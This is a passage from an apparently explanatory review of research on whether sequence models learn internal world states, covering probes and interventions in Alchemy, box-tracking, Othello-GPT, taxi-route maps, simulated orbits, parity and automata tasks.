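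The loss also depends on which beaker the model marks as empty. If beaker 2 is empty but the model has marked beaker 5 instead, it will give a very low probability to every instruction that uses beaker 5, and its loss will be high whenever one appears. Under TRIP's story loss, however, a detector could flag the wrong pair of sentences without increasing that loss.

A plausibility label also picks between only two options, so it carries at most one bit of information, and TRIP's 799 training pairs supply at most 799 bits. Alchemy's training data contains 14,628 next-instruction predictions (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022, *Baked-in State Probing*), each covering a whole sentence. Pretraining involves many more predictions.

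However, text prediction teaches a model only the parts of the state that affect what people write next, and most of the loss may come from other things, such as a writer's choice of words. Toshniwal and colleagues compared an ordinary fine-tuned BART with versions that they had also trained to describe the state. The ordinary model's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, was 2.98, and the other versions' was 2.91. The difference in loss is log 2.98 − log 2.91, or about 0.02 per token. Much better knowledge of the state barely improved the predictions, so gradient descent could reduce the loss only slightly by teaching the model the state.

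### Adding the state to the training text

Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether the ordinary model used the state to choose its next instruction. For each of 100 artificial texts, they gave BART a set of candidate instructions and checked whether the one it assigned the highest probability could be carried out. It chose a valid instruction 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for random choice. With 100 texts, the standard error is five percentage points, so the test could have missed a small benefit but not a large one.

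This seems to conflict with the intervention experiment, in which T5 and BART nearly always avoided a beaker that had just been drained. But that test was easier, because the models had been fine-tuned on simple machine-written texts and an instruction only had to avoid one or two emptied beakers. A model could pass it with the single "drained" mark that Kim and Schuster describe and still fail when an instruction's validity depends on the rest of the state.

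The researchers then applied intermediate supervision. In one version, BART learned to write either the next instruction or a description of all the beakers, with the loss

L = p L_state + (1 − p) L_next.

In another, it learned from some of the training examples to write the description before the instruction. At test time, a special marker prompted either model to describe the state, so no probe was needed.

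| BART version | Whole states | Entities | Valid next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next instruction only | 7.6 | 75.0 | 48 |
| Separate state descriptions | 57.8 | 92.2 | 70 |
| State description before the instruction | 49.3 | 90.1 | 74 |

The jump from 7.6% to 57.8% of whole states recovered exaggerates the effect of training on state descriptions, because the first figure comes from a linear probe and the second from a full decoder. The decoder that Li and colleagues attached to a frozen encoder had already reached 53.5%, though the encoder was not trained on state descriptions. The rise in valid instructions from 48% to at least 70% is better evidence, since all three models were evaluated on the same test. Training on state descriptions changed BART's output when the task was only to generate the next instruction.

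### Tracking objects in boxes

To remove Alchemy's shortcuts, Kim and Schuster designed a task with seven numbered boxes and 100 everyday objects. Each text lists the contents of the boxes, describes up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 2 contains", which the model has to complete. No operation empties a box without naming what was in it, and no arithmetic is needed. The researchers scored boxes separately by how many operations had affected them.

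GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the opening list. GPT-3.5 did much better and still got more than a quarter of boxes completely right after seven operations. All the GPT-3.5 models had been trained on code as well as text, so the researchers suggested that models learn tracking from code, perhaps because programs often change the values of variables.

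They also fine-tuned T5 on the task, and it reached near-perfect accuracy on new texts of the same kind. A randomly initialised T5 with the same training nearly always answered that the box was empty. This supports the earlier finding that success depends on pretraining, even when the model is trained on the state directly. The experiment doesn't show that a state can emerge without labels, because the training labels were the contents of the boxes.

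*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, a 2024 follow-up, compared models from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 families on the same boxes task. Some smaller models didn't follow the required format or left out boxes, so their poor scores may be partly unrelated to tracking. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes the idea that the ability needs a large model with extensive training on code. The boxes research had put the threshold at 13 billion parameters with 500 billion extra tokens of code, or seven billion parameters with two trillion. The 2026 study replaced the numbered boxes with more natural stories and found that much smaller models tracked objects far better than earlier work had reported, while people were far from perfect on the same stories.

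A model may name a box's contents correctly without having followed each change in turn. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, mainly with CodeLlama-13B, which had not been fine-tuned on the box task. The model reads from left to right, so it cannot use the name of the box in question until the end. The researchers trained probes on the vector at the last word before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. Probes for each object's location, regardless of the box in question, were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%.

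The last vector thus held the contents of one box, not the state of the whole scene. The researchers could not read updated contents from the sentences describing the operations either, where the rest of the state might have been stored. They also tested whether the model replayed the changes in order, with the box's earlier contents appearing in earlier layers, and found no such sequence. They concluded that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel, and only once it reaches the question. By their account, smaller models that other researchers fine-tuned on shuffled objects do combine changes layer by layer. They suspect that their own model did not need to do this because their texts named the object in every operation.

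When an object is put into a box, the model uses a mechanism that resembles one Prakash and colleagues traced in 2024 in texts where nothing moves. Some attention heads pass on the position where an object was mentioned, and others use that position to fetch its name. When an object is removed, the model instead marks it with a tag that makes it a less likely answer for any box, not just the one it left.

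Tang and colleagues found the tag with probes at both the object's name and the box number. The probe at the box number was more accurate, but erasing the tag there did not change the answer, so the model did not use that copy for removal. Erasing the tag at the object's name in the early layers made the removed object reappear in the answer.

In the original task each object appears only once, so removing it everywhere gives the right answer. The researchers wrote new texts in which an object appears more than once. When two boxes each held a pill and an operation removed one pill, CodeLlama-13B also dropped the other in 56% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. Erasing the tag at the best single layer corrected about three quarters of these errors.

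Another test used texts in which an object was removed and then put into another box, which has the same structure as unplugging the telephone and plugging it back in. CodeLlama-13B left the object out in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 1%. Erasing the tag corrected only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's errors, probably because the model also has to know which operation came last.

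## Board games, maps and orbits learned from sequences

The models fine-tuned on Alchemy and TextWorld were pretrained on a great deal of English, which could have supplied much of what the probes found. Researchers can avoid this by training a transformer from random parameters on sequences without ordinary language, such as lists of game moves, turns at street corners or positions of a planet. The model is trained only to predict the next item. The possible next items depend on a hidden state, such as the position on the board, which the researchers know exactly at every step.

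*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves. The models' moves were usually legal, which suggested that they tracked the board, but that study did not examine how the models represented the board internally. Li, Hopkins and colleagues examined this question in a simpler game, Othello.

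### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the trapped discs. A square can change colour several times in a game, but the list of moves contains only the squares where players placed discs. Four discs fill the centre at the start, which leaves 60 possible moves, and the model's vocabulary consists of these moves.

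The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of tournament games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. In another run, the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the error rate was still 0.02%, a result that memorising whole games could not produce.

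The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe classified 79.6% of squares correctly, not much better than the 73.3% for a linear probe trained on an untrained network. A two-layer probe reached 98.3%, against 74.6% for the untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

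### A probe with the wrong labels

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could recover the board state after all. They used the same model and changed only the labels. A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The linear probe's accuracy rose from no more than 75.0% with the labels "black" and "white" to 99.6% at the best layer with the new ones.

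A little algebra explains the difference. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The new label is then *m* = *ct*, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the hidden vector stores *m* and *t*, the colour is their product, *c* = *mt*. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum,

w₁m + w₂t + b.

This sum must be positive for black discs, both when *m* and *t* are +1 and when they are −1. Adding those two cases gives 2*b* > 0. For white discs, *m* and *t* have opposite signs and the sum must be negative, so adding the two cases gives 2*b* < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both inequalities. A two-layer probe can compute the product of *m* and *t*, which is why the original researchers found the board with one.

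The low scores also fit this account. About 53% of squares were empty in the original test data. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the others at random would be right 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the accuracy both teams obtained with black and white labels. The linear probe was therefore probably detecting the empty squares but not the colours.

The labels "mine" and "yours" make the rule for a legal move the same for both players, so a model that stores the board this way needs to learn the rule only once. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that gathered information only from every other move, and so from one player's moves at a time.

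The first linear probe failed because the model organised the facts about the board differently, even though "black" and "white" are correct labels that a person would naturally choose. The match between these colours and the model's own labels reverses with every move, so a fixed renaming, which could correct TRIP's state heads, would not have made the probe work. A low score on "has power" in the telephone story could have a similar cause if, for example, the model recorded whether each object was ready for the next event.

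### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the hidden vector at the latest move until their two-layer probe decoded a different state for that square. They repeated the edit in five successive layers. They then compared the model's top *N* predictions with the *N* legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal predictions and missed legal moves.

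Across 1,000 positions, the edited model made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the edited boards. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The model could not have memorised the legal moves for these boards from its training games.

These edits used gradient descent, which might have found a route through the network that the model does not normally use. Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit. To the hidden vector in each layer, they added a multiple of the direction that their linear probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way reduced errors from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

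The edits to Othello-GPT are stronger evidence than the Alchemy experiment, where the edited information could have been a single mark for "drained". Each edit changes how the model represents the contents of a particular square, and the predicted moves change as the rules require. Othello-GPT therefore learned and used an intermediate state for which it had no labels. The training data favoured this outcome, because twenty million games contain more than a billion moves to predict, and whether a move is legal depends directly on the discs around it.

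### Whether local rules produce the board

A model could track the board accurately using thousands of local rules, each covering a few squares in a particular arrangement, without a general procedure for flipping discs. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (jylin04 and colleagues, 2024), cited in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), concluded from OthelloGPT's internal computations that it works this way.

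Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs that the model finds legal moves in more than one way. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable in an earlier layer than all 64 squares of the board, which should not happen if the model always works out the board first. They suggested that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But edits to the model's internal board worked on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model was still using the board, probably alongside the simpler rules.

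*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* does not refute the editing experiments, because local rules can write the contents of each square into the hidden vector, where later layers can read them. However, a collection of local rules may fail on unusual positions that a general procedure would handle. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which used about 133,000 tournament games and 23.8 million synthetic ones, takes the ability to learn Othello as evidence that models internalise rules instead of memorising patterns. This ability does not show whether a model uses local rules or a general procedure, since a model can apply local rules to games it has never seen.

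### Two ways to track a permutation

It is easier to identify a model's procedure when the task is simple enough for researchers to list the possible procedures in advance. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used sequences of shuffles. Three or five objects stand in a row, each token rearranges them, and the model has to give the resulting order after every token. Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation. The researchers trained models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sequences of 100 shuffles with the loss

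L = −Σ log p(s_t | a₀ … a_t),

where *a_t* is the shuffle at step *t* and *s_t* is the order after it. The order is therefore a labelled output in this experiment. What nobody labelled is how the model should compute it.

A person would apply the shuffles one at a time. A transformer that did the same would need about one layer per shuffle, and none of these models has 100 layers. But shuffles can be grouped without changing the result:

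a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

One layer can combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the next can combine those pairs into groups of four, and so on. After *l* layers, a vector can cover 2^*l* shuffles, so seven layers are enough for 100.

Some models showed evidence of this grouping. Others seemed to compute the parity of the order first, which is whether producing that order takes an even or an odd number of two-object swaps. Parity rules out half the possible orders, and these models then used grouping to find the right one among the rest. No model showed signs of applying the shuffles one at a time.

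Part of the evidence came from activation patching. The researchers changed the first shuffle in a sequence, restored the original hidden vectors up to some position in one layer, and checked whether the original answer returned. The length of sequence they had to restore grew exponentially with the layer's depth, as grouping predicts. The accuracy of probes for the order also rose roughly exponentially with depth.

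In the models that computed parity first, a linear probe could read parity from early layers. In the others, the probe could read it only from the last layer or not at all. As with black and white in Othello, the probe failed even though the models had information that determined the answer, since they gave the right order and the order determines the parity.

The order of the training examples alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two. Pretrained Pythia models tended to use grouping alone, while those that started from random parameters tended to use parity. Training a Pythia model on parity first led it to use parity even if it was pretrained. Both mechanisms worked on sequences of the trained length, but models that used grouping alone generally remained accurate on longer ones.

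*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that if one block of layers can track each part of a system, a stack of those blocks can track the whole system. A lookup table turns the results of one block into inputs for the next. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

### Merging and separating histories

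A probe depends on the researcher's choice of labels. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed two tests that use only a model's outputs. They rest on a theorem from the 1950s by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, which applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A model that has learned the states should therefore pass two tests:

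- **Merging.** If two histories lead to the same state, the model allows the same continuations after both.
- **Separating.** If they lead to different states, the model allows the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

For example, a corridor has five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A walker starts at position 1 and moves left (L) or right (R), but cannot go past either end.

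| Histories | Positions reached | What a correct model does |
|---|---|---|
| R, and R R L | 2 and 2 | Allows the same continuations after both |
| R R, and R | 3 and 2 | Allows L L after R R but not after R |

Both L and R are possible from positions 2 and 3, so testing only the next move cannot show whether the model distinguishes the two positions. Testing L L can, because that sequence is possible only from position 3. If the model allowed L L after R R L but not after R, it would fail to treat those two histories as leading to the same position, even though its predictions for the next single move could be perfect.

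The separating test measures recall, the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the model's differences that are real. Suppose that, for the second pair, the model correctly allows L L only after R R but also wrongly rejects a single R after the history R. For continuations of up to two moves, the only real difference is L L, so recall is 1/1. The model has two differences, L L and R, so precision is 1/2.

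The researchers give a more extreme example of why legal next moves are weak evidence. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a player can drop a disc into any column that is not full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main application was a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and turned routes between them into sequences of directions, such as "north" and "east". They trained some models on shortest routes, some on routes that allowed for traffic, and some on random walks. Each sequence started with the origin and the destination, so the state consisted of the current intersection and the destination.

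All the models produced valid routes for at least 96% of new pairs of places. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The table shows the models' percentage scores on the older tests and the new ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Merging | Separating, precision | Separating, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
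| Shortest with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| None (untrained) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe could read the current intersection almost perfectly from the model trained on random walks. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model allowed different continuations half of the time. Its vectors must therefore have contained other information about the route that affected its predictions. The model's merging score was 100% when only the next turn was compared, so the differences appeared only further along the route.

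The merging test is strict. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history, and the pair failed if the model gave any turn in those continuations a probability below 1% after the other. If the continuations had 40 turns each and every turn had a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, only 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or 30%, of pairs would pass. A model with a nearly correct map and rare errors could therefore score low. The separating test can also penalise a model trained on shortest routes for rejecting a legal turn that leads away from the destination.

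Two further experiments suggest that rare, random errors are not the whole explanation. In the first, the researchers drew a street map from routes generated by the model trained on random walks. It included streets in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

In the second, they created detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns. When they replaced 10% of turns, only 8% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were valid, compared with 99% without detours. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes every time, and 74% of its routes were valid even with three quarters of the turns replaced. Its internal map was imperfect, but its training had included many indirect routes.

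Vafa and colleagues also applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% on merging and at least 99% on both separating scores. With detours, at least 96% of its games remained legal. The tournament version scored 0% on merging, and only 5% of its games remained legal when random legal moves replaced 10% of its choices. It failed even though the two-layer probe had been right about 90.6% of squares in this version.

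Expert players avoid many legal moves, which may have made the tournament version's merging score too harsh. The detour result is harder to dismiss. In both Othello and taxi routes, the models trained on random behaviour handled unusual situations best. A model trained on skilled players or drivers can predict well without learning the states those people rarely reach.

The researchers found a similar gap in language models they had not trained. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every fully specified puzzle about three people in three seats. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, the model accepted the same further clues in only 21% of the cases tested.

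### From planetary positions to forces

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model could apply what it had learned to a different task. Their main example came from the history of physics. Johannes Kepler accurately described the paths of the planets in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with laws that also apply to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, then tested whether it had learned laws like Newton's or could only predict the planets' paths.

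The model predicted positions in new solar systems very well. Its mean squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the previous one. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which follows Newton's law,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points along each orbit. The model's predictions for the remaining points were poor.

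The researchers repeated the test on 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. For five samples, which they call galaxies, the search returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance *r*. For comparison, the researchers made predictions by looking up the known points with the most similar masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

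The researchers concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for this because each came from 1,000 randomly chosen predictions by the same fine-tuned model. When no simple formula fits a set of predictions, a search can return a different poor fit each time. The results do show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

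A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no model could work out that mass from the positions, and predicting the next position does not require it. The researchers allowed for this by including the true force at two points on each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that the model only had to account for changes in distance along the orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression still returned the wrong law, F ∝ *m*₁/e^*r*. The comparison with looked-up points still favors the lookup method, because it received the masses directly and the transformer did not.

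A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions from an orbit, with the correct force for ten of them, and had to predict the force for the rest. Most predictions were poor, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the quantity as well as calculate it.

Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues that did obtain Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network trained on orbits, but that network had Newton's laws of motion built into its structure. The transformer had to learn everything from the positions, and its training rewarded any method that predicted them accurately.

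### Carrying the board over to a new task

A model with a decodable state carries it over to a new task if it learns the task in terms of that state. For example, suppose researchers fine-tune an Othello model to answer "yes" for a certain board, using only one order of moves that leads to it. A model that carries the board over should also answer "yes" after any other order of moves that leads to the same board.

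Vafa and colleagues tested this by randomly labeling each board 0 or 1 and fine-tuning a model on 100 examples. They repeated the procedure with 100 sets of labels. They scored how consistently the model gave the same answer for the same board and how well it distinguished different boards. On both scores, 1 is the best possible and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Their transformer was not Othello-GPT, but it was also trained on Othello moves, and 99.9% of its top predictions were legal. It scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same examples, scored 0.71 and 0.84.

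On this test, learning to predict moves had not helped at all. The results were very different when the new task was to answer a natural question about the board:

| New task | Accuracy without Othello training | Accuracy with Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether Black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

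The transformer had clearly learned something useful for these tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that the answers depend on simple counts of discs, which a model can compute from information about each square separately. To predict random labels, the model has to recognise the whole board and ignore the order of the moves. If its vectors contain both the board and traces of the move order, fine-tuning on 100 examples can fit the labels using either the board or those traces.

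The published scores do not support the researchers' claim that models with better scores on the random-label test also transferred better to these three tasks. The researchers combined the two scores into one ratio, in which higher is better, and reported its correlations with the results on the new tasks without plus or minus signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores of all ten models gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. These match the reported values in size, to within rounding, but they are negative, so models with better ratios tended to be less accurate. Much of this negative correlation comes from an untrained recurrent network, an older kind of sequence model, which had by far the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on the third task. The accuracies in the table are therefore better evidence of what the transformer can carry over than its scores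 on random labels.

The study also suggests that the models may learn which moves are legal instead of the full board. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and a model can predict a legal move without telling them apart. After fine-tuning on random labels, the transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same answer if their legal moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned models to predict the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong in some squares but still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

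## Parity and two-step questions trained on the final answer only

A model trained on Othello moves gets feedback about the board at every move, far more than a model trained only on a final answer. Whether the final answer is enough for a model to learn the intermediate steps depends largely on whether learning only some of them improves its answers. Researchers have studied this with tasks whose steps they can calculate exactly, such as parity and binary addition, and with questions that combine two facts.

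### Parity with and without the steps

The parity of a set of bits is even if the set contains an even number of ones, and odd otherwise. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied bit-subset parity, in which only half of the bits count and the model has to find out which. For *d* random bits, of which those at positions i₁ to i_{d/2} count, the label is

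y = (−1)^(x_{i₁} + … + x_{i_{d/2}}),

which is +1 for even and −1 for odd.

For example, take eight bits of which positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 count. For the input 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1, a running total gives the answer in four steps:

| Position | Bit | Ones so far | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | even |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | odd |

With the final label only, the training example consists of the eight bits and the label "odd". There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, and 35 of them give "odd" for this input. Each further example would rule out about half of the remaining choices, so a handful of examples contain enough information to identify the right one.

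Gradient descent does not eliminate candidates this way, and here a partial solution does not lower the loss. Suppose the model uses positions 2, 3 and 5 but not position 8. The missing bit reverses the answer half the time, so the model is right 50% of the time, the same as if it used none of them. Its loss cannot fall below log 2 (about 0.69) until it uses all four positions.

If the running totals are also labels, the first label is a copy of one input bit, and the model only has to learn which of the eight it is. Each later label combines the previous total with one more bit. Learning each step now lowers the loss by itself.

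Wies and colleagues used subtotals arranged in a tree instead of running totals. In the example, the labels would be the parity of positions 2 and 3 (odd), the parity of positions 5 and 8 (even), and the parity of all four (odd). Each label still depends on only two earlier values. The model outputs the subtotals after the input, and at test time it uses its own earlier predictions as input.

The researchers trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. It easily learned the 32-bit task with the intermediate labels but learned nothing on 32 bits without them. According to the main text, the 32-bit run without the labels lasted more than two million training steps, but a footnote mentions two million steps only for 18 bits and 100,000 for most other sizes. When a model learned the task, its accuracy usually jumped quickly from chance to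 above 95%.

The gradient shows how little a final label contributes. Let *s* be the model's score for "even", and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−ys)). For a parameter θ, with *g* = ∂s/∂θ and E standing for the average over all inputs, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = ½ E[tanh(s/2) g] − ½ E[y g].

Only the second term depends on which positions count. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the squared correlations between *g* and all possible parities add up to at most 1. This means *g* cannot correlate strongly with many of them at once. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 of 32 bits, which limits the typical correlation to about 1/24,500. The average over a batch of *n* examples has random noise of about 1/√n, so an update would need hundreds of millions of examples before the signal stood out. For the parity of two bits, there are only 496 pairs, and the limit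 is about 1/22.

Wies and colleagues proved that the number of updates a simple recurrent network needs grows only polynomially with *d* when it is trained with the intermediate labels. Without those labels, the number grows exponentially, according to an earlier result they cite. The exponential result covers gradient descent on the average over all inputs, but training on small random batches can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting parameters.

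They extended the positive result to every function computable in polynomial time by treating each logic gate's output as an intermediate label. This requires many labels, and they left open whether a few would be enough.

Parity is an extreme case, because most stories offer partial clues, and a model that tracks only some of the objects should still do better than chance. TRIP's failed training run may have involved a milder version of the same difficulty. Ordinary arithmetic lies between parity and stories. Wies and colleagues cite work by Nye and colleagues in which a model added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy when trained to write the intermediate calculations, and about 35% when trained without them.

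### Progress that the loss does not show

If a partial solution doesn't lower the loss, a model could learn some of the steps before its loss improves. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for this in small transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search, with the loss computed only on the output. For six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training budgets and then dropped sharply.

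Binary addition shows why. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the two digits in column *i* and *c*ᵢ is the carry from the previous column, the output digit is

z_i = (x_i + y_i + c_i) mod 2.

The output is the parity of three bits: the two digits and the carry. A model that computes the carry but cannot yet combine it with the two digits predicts the output no better than before.

Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes for such intermediate values on 10,000 examples and compared them with the same probes on a randomly initialised model. In addition and multiplication, probes could read the carries for the early columns while the loss was still flat. In the graph search, they could read the queue, the list of points still to visit. The researchers call these "quiet features" and found them both by comparing separate runs with different budgets and by following single runs over time.

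They then erased the information along the probe's direction, as described earlier for interventions, and measured the loss. Some of their results are:

| Task | Information erased | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after erasing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition | Next digit of first number | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
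| 32-bit addition | Next digit of first number | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.789 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16-bit multiplication | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Graph search, 11 points | Queue | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

The effects are specific to the erased information, which is good evidence that the models used it, but the effects vary greatly in size. A loss of 0.031 per digit still corresponds to a typical probability of 97% for the correct digit, so the 16-bit model must have had most of the carry information it needed in some other form. Erasing the next digit made no difference at 16 bits but made the 32-bit model perform worse than random guessing.

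The losses before erasure also show that these models had mostly learned their tasks, so the erasures are evidence that successful models use these values. The evidence that the values were present earlier, during the plateau, comes only from the probes. Many of the quiet features became harder to read again at the largest budgets, which complicates the link between the two results. The researchers suggest that the models may have switched to other representations, but they did not test this.

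Naidu and colleagues also describe a 2022 study of parity by Barak and colleagues, which found that a network's parameters steadily approached the solution before its accuracy improved. That study measured the parameters, whereas the probes show that a model can compute recognisable intermediate values before they help it answer.

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) found partial learning by examining only a model's answers in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*. Their benchmark, Alchemy, is unrelated to the beaker dataset of the same name. Each stone has a colour, size, roundness and reward value, giving 108 possible stones. Each puzzle places eight of them at the corners of a cube, and potions move a stone along the edges. The model receives examples from one puzzle and has to predict which stone results from a new potion or sequence of potions.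 Its training loss covers only that final stone.

In one version, the examples show the results of two to five potions in a row, and the model has to work out what a single potion does. Accuracy rose to 12.5% and stayed there for a long time. A random guess among 108 stones would score 0.9%, while a random guess among the eight stones in the puzzle would score 12.5%. The researchers split the accuracy into three parts:

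P(correct) = P(one of the eight) × P(right four, given the eight) × P(right stone, given the four).

On the plateau, this product is 1 × ½ × ¼, or one in eight. The model had learned which stones were possible but nothing about which of them the potion produces. Someone who took one in eight as chance would have concluded that the model had learned nothing. The plateau lasted longer when the examples contained longer sequences of potions.

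In another version, the examples left out one pair of potions, which split the cube into two halves. The correct answer was always in the half opposite the starting stone. During training, the rate at which the model chose the correct half fell below chance (50%) before it rose. It fell because the model had learned one part of the problem, using the reward values to find the starting stone's neighbours, and two of the three neighbours are in the wrong half. When the researchers removed the starting stone's reward value at test time, the dip disappeared.

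All of this evidence comes from the model's answers, so it does not show whether anything was developing inside the model during the plateau at 12.5%. The researchers looked for further partial skills in the answers at that stage and found none.

### Right answers from fewer steps

Even a model that masters the end task may never compute the steps a person would use. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, examined this for automata, which are systems that move between a finite number of states according to a fixed rule:

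q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t).

Here σ_t is the input at step *t* and q_t is the state after it. Parity over a whole string is a simple example with two states, where a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A recurrent network can apply the rule once for each input, but a transformer has too few layers to do this for a long string.

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer does not have to compute the intermediate states one at a time. For parity, one layer is enough. Attention averages the bits, which gives the number of ones, and the feedforward network determines whether that number is odd. For a walker in a corridor, two layers are enough. The model finds when the walker was last at a wall and adds up the moves since then. For any automaton, a transformer can combine the steps in groups, as the models that tracked permutations did.

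The researchers call all of these "shortcuts". Such a method can be correct for every input, unlike a shortcut that relies on suspicious wording in a story, but it skips the intermediate states. A parity model of this kind represents a count, and a corridor model can represent the last contact with a wall without representing every earlier position.

In experiments, transformers with up to 16 layers learned 19 automata on sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs was usually over 99% accurate, although training was unstable. The models trained on the corridor task had attention heads that picked out the nearest wall contact, as expected from the proof.

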